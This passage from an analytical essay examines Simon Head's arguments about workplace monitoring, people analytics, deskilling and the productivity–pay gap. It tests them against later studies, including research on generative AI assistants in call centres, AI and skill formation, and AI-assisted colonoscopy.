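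An account like this favours low-paid teachers. Stephanie Juarez, who had no tenure, cost $43,447 and brought in $113,960. Head gives her "profit" as $86,411, but the difference is $70,513, which also fits better with his statement that she was four times as profitable as a colleague on the tenure track. The university later took the figures off its website to "refine" them. Head does not report that it rewarded or dismissed anyone because of them, so this system rated teachers without the other steps in Amazon's loop.

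### People analytics

While scanners and KPIs measure output, people analytics, the subject of Head's 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books, measures how employees behave at work. Alex Pentland and his colleagues at MIT developed the sociometric badge, which employees wear round the neck. Its microphones and sensors record how often the wearer speaks, in what tone and with what body language. Humanyze, a company Pentland co-founded, turns the data into a diagram that shows each person as a circle and better relationships as thicker lines between circles.

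Pentland described a team of eight at a meeting in Japan. In a diagram of the first day, the two Japanese members had thin lines, meaning they contributed little. By the seventh day they were contributing more, and the people who had dominated were holding back. Head concludes that managers had been nudging them. Perhaps they had, but people also talk more once they know each other, and the diagram doesn't show whether the team made better decisions.

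VoloMetrix, which Microsoft bought in 2015, measured workers' contacts without a badge. Its Network Efficiency Index divides the hours an employee spends emailing and meeting colleagues by the number of "network connections" she has. A colleague counts as a connection only if the two are in touch often enough, including at least twice a month in a group of five or fewer.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each spend 40 hours a month on email and meetings. Anna exchanges brief messages with 20 colleagues and scores 40 ÷ 20, or 2 hours per connection. Ben works with four engineers to find out why a product keeps failing, and scores 40 ÷ 4, or 10. If fewer hours per connection means greater efficiency, Anna is five times as efficient as Ben. He could nearly match her score by sending two short emails a month to 16 more people. If that took him two hours, he would score 42 ÷ 20, or 2.1, without getting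 any closer to fixing the product. Large meetings would worsen his score, because the hours count but a meeting of six or more people creates no connections.

Much of Head's evidence here comes from vendors' advertising, so Skidelsky's complaint about manuals applies again. The software firm Hubstaff, for example, has a commercial motive for claiming that companies can monitor "almost 100 percent" of what employees do. Employees can also refuse to be monitored. Journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* in London arrived one Monday in January 2016 to find heat and motion sensors under their desks, and management removed the sensors after protests.

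### Effects on health

Head's figures on physical health come from a University of Wisconsin study of seven AT&T telephone companies. He writes that intense monitoring led to 27 per cent more complaints of shoulder pain or stiffness, 23 per cent more of neck pressure and 21 per cent more of back pain. He took them from a 2017 paper by the National Workrights Institute, a campaigning organisation. The figures appear to come originally from a survey that Michael Smith, Pascale Carayon and colleagues published in 1992 as *Employee stress and health complaints in jobs with and without electronic performance monitoring*.

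As that title indicates, Smith and his colleagues compared monitored employees with unmonitored ones. Such a comparison can't show that monitoring "led to" anything, because the monitored jobs may also have been faster or more repetitive. The survey is also a quarter of a century older than the essay in which Head uses it to argue against badges and phone-tracking software.

Later research supports Head's claims about stress better than his claims about aching shoulders. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples of workers and found somewhat more stress among monitored workers and no evidence that monitoring improved performance. A 2022 essay in The New York Review of Books describes a survey of call centres by researchers at Cornell and McMaster universities, in which monitoring caused as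 much stress as abusive customers did.

The pace that monitoring lets managers demand may be part of the problem. *The Implications of Digital Employee Monitoring and People Analytics for Power Relations* (Manokha, 2020) cites several studies that link digital monitoring to more intense work and, through it, to stress and burnout. If pace causes most of the harm, an employer could reduce that harm by lowering the targets while keeping the scanners. Head's evidence from Bell Canada suggests that workers objected more to the target than to being watched. In one survey there, 70 per cent of workers said they had difficulty serving a customer well while keeping calls short, and that this added to their stress.

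## What happens to skill, pay and power

Head thinks these systems hold down pay as well as skill. Once the software contains the skill, a company can hire cheaper workers and replace them easily, so they have little bargaining power. Owners and senior managers then keep most of what the workers add to output. Head made this argument in his 1996 essay in The New York Review of Books and repeated much of it in 2018.

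Head draws his evidence for the early steps largely from employers. In 1995 the chief executive of Manpower, a temporary-work agency, boasted that "we can manufacture a skilled worker" out of a high-school graduate, and one of his executives told Head that basic computer training took two months. Later that year the United Auto Workers lost a long strike at Caterpillar, which builds heavy machinery, partly because the company could replace nearly all the strikers with temporary staff.

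*Mindless* describes a second way that software can keep pay low. In the Amazon chapter that ZNetwork reprints, Head writes that the pressure of rising targets keeps employees "off balance" and so poorly placed to win higher wages. That could happen even in a job that never needed much skill, so it explains warehouse pay better than deskilling does.

### Pay and output since 1973

According to Head's 1996 essay, output per worker in American private business outside farming rose by 25 per cent between 1973 and 1995, while real hourly pay fell by 12 per cent. Pay per unit of output therefore fell by about 30 per cent. For example, a worker who at first earned $10 an hour and made ten items in that hour would be paid $1 per item. By the end, she would earn $8.80 for making 12.5 items, or about 70 cents per item.

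That overstates what employers saved. The output figure covers everyone from the chief executive down, but the pay figure covers only "production and non-supervisory workers", the 80 per cent or so below the higher executive, managerial and technical levels. The pay figure also leaves out benefits such as health insurance.

The left-leaning Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) covers the same group of workers but counts their benefits as part of pay. It also measures output across the whole economy and deducts depreciation. On these figures, output per hour rose by 20 per cent between 1973 and 1995 and pay fell by 2 per cent, so pay per unit of output fell by a little over 18 per cent.

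The gap between productivity and pay has kept growing. From the end of 1979 to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 96 per cent and typical pay by 33 per cent, according to the latest figures in the Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap*.

Head was therefore right that the gap was real and would last, but the timing doesn't fit his explanation very well. Pay per unit of output fell by about 17 per cent in the sixteen years to the end of 1995, and by another 18 per cent over the next 31 years or so. If software were the main cause, the fall should have sped up as companies installed ERP packages and call-centre scripts, but it slowed. Head could point to the early reengineering at insurers, but Davenport and Short's findings suggest that few other firms had followed by 1990.

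Head also borrows the banker Felix Rohatyn's claim that the money went to owners and "a new technological aristocracy". The Economic Policy Institute agrees that it went partly to highly paid employees and partly to profits. But some figures that Head takes from a Federal Reserve governor don't show owners getting a larger share through interest and dividends. Wage earners' share of income gains fell from 52 per cent in 1981–89 to 38 per cent in 1993, while the share paid out as capital income stayed at 28 per cent.

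### Other causes of low pay

Winston Fletcher, who reviewed the 2003 book for Times Higher Education, doubted that lost skill alone explained the widening gap between rich and poor. He listed other causes, including cheap immigrant labour, bosses' growing ability to get around regulators and the rising affluence of the professional classes. Economists usually put more weight on trade, the decline of unions and the demand for skills.

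The argument about skills also begins with computers. According to the summary in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), computers reduced demand for routine work such as bookkeeping and raised demand for people who could do work that computers could not, such as programming. Pay shifted in line with that demand. For every $1,000 earned by men with only a high-school education, male college graduates earned $1,690 in 1980 and $2,243 in 2001, according to a 2004 review in The New York Review of Books.

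Head accepts part of the skills-shortage explanation, since he expects people who can design the software to stay scarce and expensive. But he disagrees with its implication that more education should raise pay. He called it an "illusion" that training could bring back large numbers of secure, well-paid jobs, because the redesigned companies don't need many skilled people.

Trade puts American workers in competition with lower-paid workers abroad. By 1996 over 80 per cent of American workers were in services, and trade seems a weak explanation for those services that cannot be imported, such as haircuts. But networks have made some services tradeable. In a study by Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, 89 per cent of the support agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and answered questions from American small businesses. In jobs like these, trade and software are parts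 of the same explanation.

The decline of unions is the biggest problem for the order of events in Head's argument. Membership fell from 35.5 per cent of American workers at the end of the Second World War to about 13 per cent in the early 2000s. Head says that service companies had hardly any unions when the reengineers arrived. Their employees were already weak, so the software can't have been the original cause of their weakness.

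Head has a better case in the car industry. In the late 1970s two thirds of hourly workers at parts makers belonged to the United Auto Workers, but by the mid-1990s only a quarter did. The big manufacturers had moved production to mostly non-union suppliers, which Head argues was possible because the manufacturers had made the work simple enough for anyone to take on. Simplifying the work did help to weaken the union here, though mainly by making outsourcing easier rather than through the use of computers.

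The Economic Policy Institute blames policy for nearly all of the gap, including a lower minimum wage, weak labour law and governments' tolerance of unemployment. Like Head, it argues mainly from timing, and it gives no figure for how much each policy contributed. But its explanation, unlike Head's, covers workers in jobs that software barely touched. Head's 1996 essay never compares pay at companies that reengineered with pay at those that did not, or says what IBM Credit's deal structurers earned. Software probably made some workers easier to replace, and employers could take advantage of that because unions and labour law were already weak.

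### Better output or greater skill?

Head described software that applied rules written by programmers. Generative AI learns from examples, so it may pick up some of the unwritten "practice" that he thought a CBS could not hold. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this in customer support, one of the settings Head wrote about, in a study published in The Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025.

A large software company gave its support agents an assistant built on a GPT language model. It read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Agents followed about 38 per cent of the suggestions. The company brought in the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents before and after they got it, using colleagues who didn't have it yet as a comparison group. The data cover 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got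 access.

On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve. Agents with less than a month's experience gained most, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. An agent with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as one with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The quality of the best agents' chats fell slightly.

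The assistant's makers labelled the conversations of top performers and trained the model on them, much as Taylor took his "one best way" from skilful workmen. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ask whether workers should be paid for such data.

These gains show that output improved, but that doesn't necessarily mean workers became more skilled, since an agent who copies good replies may know no more than before. The researchers could check because the assistant sometimes broke down. At least some agents had learned something, because those who had used the assistant still did better during these outages than they had before they got it. This was especially true of those who had used it longest and followed it most closely.

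The result weakens the claim in the subtitle of *Mindless* that smarter machines make humans dumber, but it leaves much of Head's argument about bargaining intact. An employer whose workers can gain six months' worth of experience in two months has less reason to pay for experience. This deskills the job, even though the person doing it may be learning. The study has no data on wages, so it doesn't show whether pay suffered.

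In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they gave randomly selected customer-service agents at Alibaba an assistant that drafted diagnoses and solutions. Weaker agents gained most. The top fifth got worse ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem. Those agents used the assistant less than others did and were more sceptical of it, so blind trust is an unlikely cause. The researchers suspect that the assistant disrupted how these agents handled several chats at once.

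Experiments that take the AI away have mostly found worse results than the call-centre outages did. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants did twelve fraction problems, some with access to GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then everyone did three more without help. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, against 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and the AI could help weak participants pass that screen. The second trial used a fairer screen, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65 per cent, while those who said they had asked for hints scored 76 per cent.

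The participants had practised less, and some may have stopped trying because they got the same fee however well they did. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot can hardly have made adults forget fractions. The result matters more for people who are learning a job.

The evidence on skill is mixed. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised test of 211 people. Those given access to an assistant later scored higher without it, and most of the gain lasted a week. In both studies, people who used the AI to understand the material did better than those who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so the difference may be partly because keener learners asked for explanations.

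The longest tests of AI's effect on skill come from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in procedures done without AI, the share in which the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before they started using it to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics replied that the patients before and after were different and that other measures of detection had not clearly fallen, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

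Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after they used such a system. The inexperienced doctors found larger polyps in 31.9 per cent of procedures before they had the AI and in 39.5 per cent with it. After the researchers took it away, the novices' detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, returned to its original level. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed throughout. The AI therefore improved the novices' output without changing their skill. The group was small, and three of the seven novices did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest loss or gain in skill.

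### Managers' choices

Head blames managers for what happens to workers. In his 2018 essay in The New York Review of Books, he attacks two books by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, *The Second Machine Age* (2014) and *Machine, Platform, Crowd* (2017), for hiding managers' decisions. Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that we need "to let the technologies of the second machine age do their work" and then deal with the challenges. Head calls this techno-determinism. On this view, low pay and constant monitoring result from technology, so no manager is responsible for them and the state has to look after the casualties. He counted eighteen references to Amazon in the two books, all to its technological breakthroughs, and found none to labour unions.

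Head has a point about the omissions, but he goes too far when he calls the two men "propagandists". A writer can expect a technology to spread without thinking that its effects are fixed, and Brynjolfsson's later work leaves them open. In *Generative AI at Work*, he and his co-authors say that a firm could use a generative AI tool to replace its weaker workers or to train them. They say less about who makes that choice, the question that interests Head.

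Rich clients still get service without scripts from their bankers and doctors, in what Head calls the "concierge economy". This suggests that scripting is a choice. But those clients pay a great deal, so he needs an example that ordinary customers can afford.

Head cites Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University, who compared call centres in Germany and the United States. German employees elect works councils, which have a legal right to share in certain workplace decisions, including those on monitoring technology. This right is called codetermination. Head reports her finding that employees in the German telecommunications industry had used it to limit how far managers could track them in real time or set their pace by computer. Many worked in self-managed teams that influenced their workload and how they talked to customers, without the scripts common in America. Stress and staff turnover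 were lower, pay was higher and service was better.

Works councils may not explain all of this difference between the two countries, because German agents had often come through an apprenticeship system that America lacks. But Doellgast also found better results in German workplaces with works councils than in those without employee representation, even though both had the same national training system. That makes her research Head's best evidence. It wasn't an experiment, though, so companies with strong councils may also differ in other ways, and she published it in 2008 and 2009, well before generative AI.

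Codetermination law helps only where employees have a council and are willing to use it. Amazon watched its packers at Augsburg closely, even though they too were in Germany. In 2012 Amazon's managers in Leipzig refused to negotiate over pay with the union Ver.di, on the grounds that employees should be "thinking about their customers".

### Coordination and automation

Head's remedies follow from his view that the problem is power. In 1996 he wanted stronger rights to organise and strike, works councils for sectors without unions, and federal support for employee-owned companies. *Mindless* adds other models, including the Mondragon cooperatives in Spain and the Scandinavian practice of letting employees help design software. To achieve these changes, Head wants a political coalition of the people who lose from the present system. He admits that customers would pay more and might wait longer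 for parcels, and that they would lose far more money than Amazon's workers would gain, but he thinks the damage to workers' lives matters more.

Spinuzzi (2004) found the remedies in the 2003 book vague. He argued that scientific management survives because it seems to give large organisations control in a confusing environment, and that a worried chief executive won't hand control to workers without some assurance that the organisation will hold together. He also doubted that people who change jobs often would stay long enough to learn a craft.

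The call centres Doellgast studied are the best reply to the first point. They still had to route calls and keep customers' records in order, but their employees limited the use of the system to time and pace each person. A company can know where every parcel is without ranking its packers by speed, although managers would lose a way of seeing who is slow. Head has less of an answer on job changes, though turnover was lower where employees had more say.

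Skidelsky's objection is harder to answer. He asks why a company wouldn't use robots if software can reduce workers to something close to them. He pointed to Amazon's 2012 purchase of Kiva, a maker of warehouse robots, and expected machines to replace the workers eventually. If Head describes these jobs accurately, a policy built around keeping them makes less sense.

Amazon's robots have so far taken over the picker's walking but left much of the picking to people. Automation has gone further in customer service. Ni and colleagues describe a system on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in which a chatbot responds to every customer first, choosing from a fixed set of solutions, and people handle only the cases it fails to resolve. That system dates from around the start of 2024. Newer AI agents don't need a fixed list, so they can take more of the remaining cases.

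The jobs at risk may include ones that managers haven't yet reduced to rules. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6 to 12 per cent. These figures don't prove that AI caused the fall. If it did, companies are dropping beginners and keeping experienced workers, whereas Head expected software to let them do without experience.

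Head's best reply is that automation is also a management decision. He noted in 1996 that managers in Germany and the Netherlands needed the works council's agreement on matters such as reengineering and training. A council with that power could slow automation or win retraining and a share of the savings, but it can't help people the company never hires. Skidelsky would rather accept the loss of jobs and turn it into leisure, as John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1930. But people without wages can enjoy leisure only if they get some of what the machines produce, and Skidelsky expects managers to face no pressure to share it.
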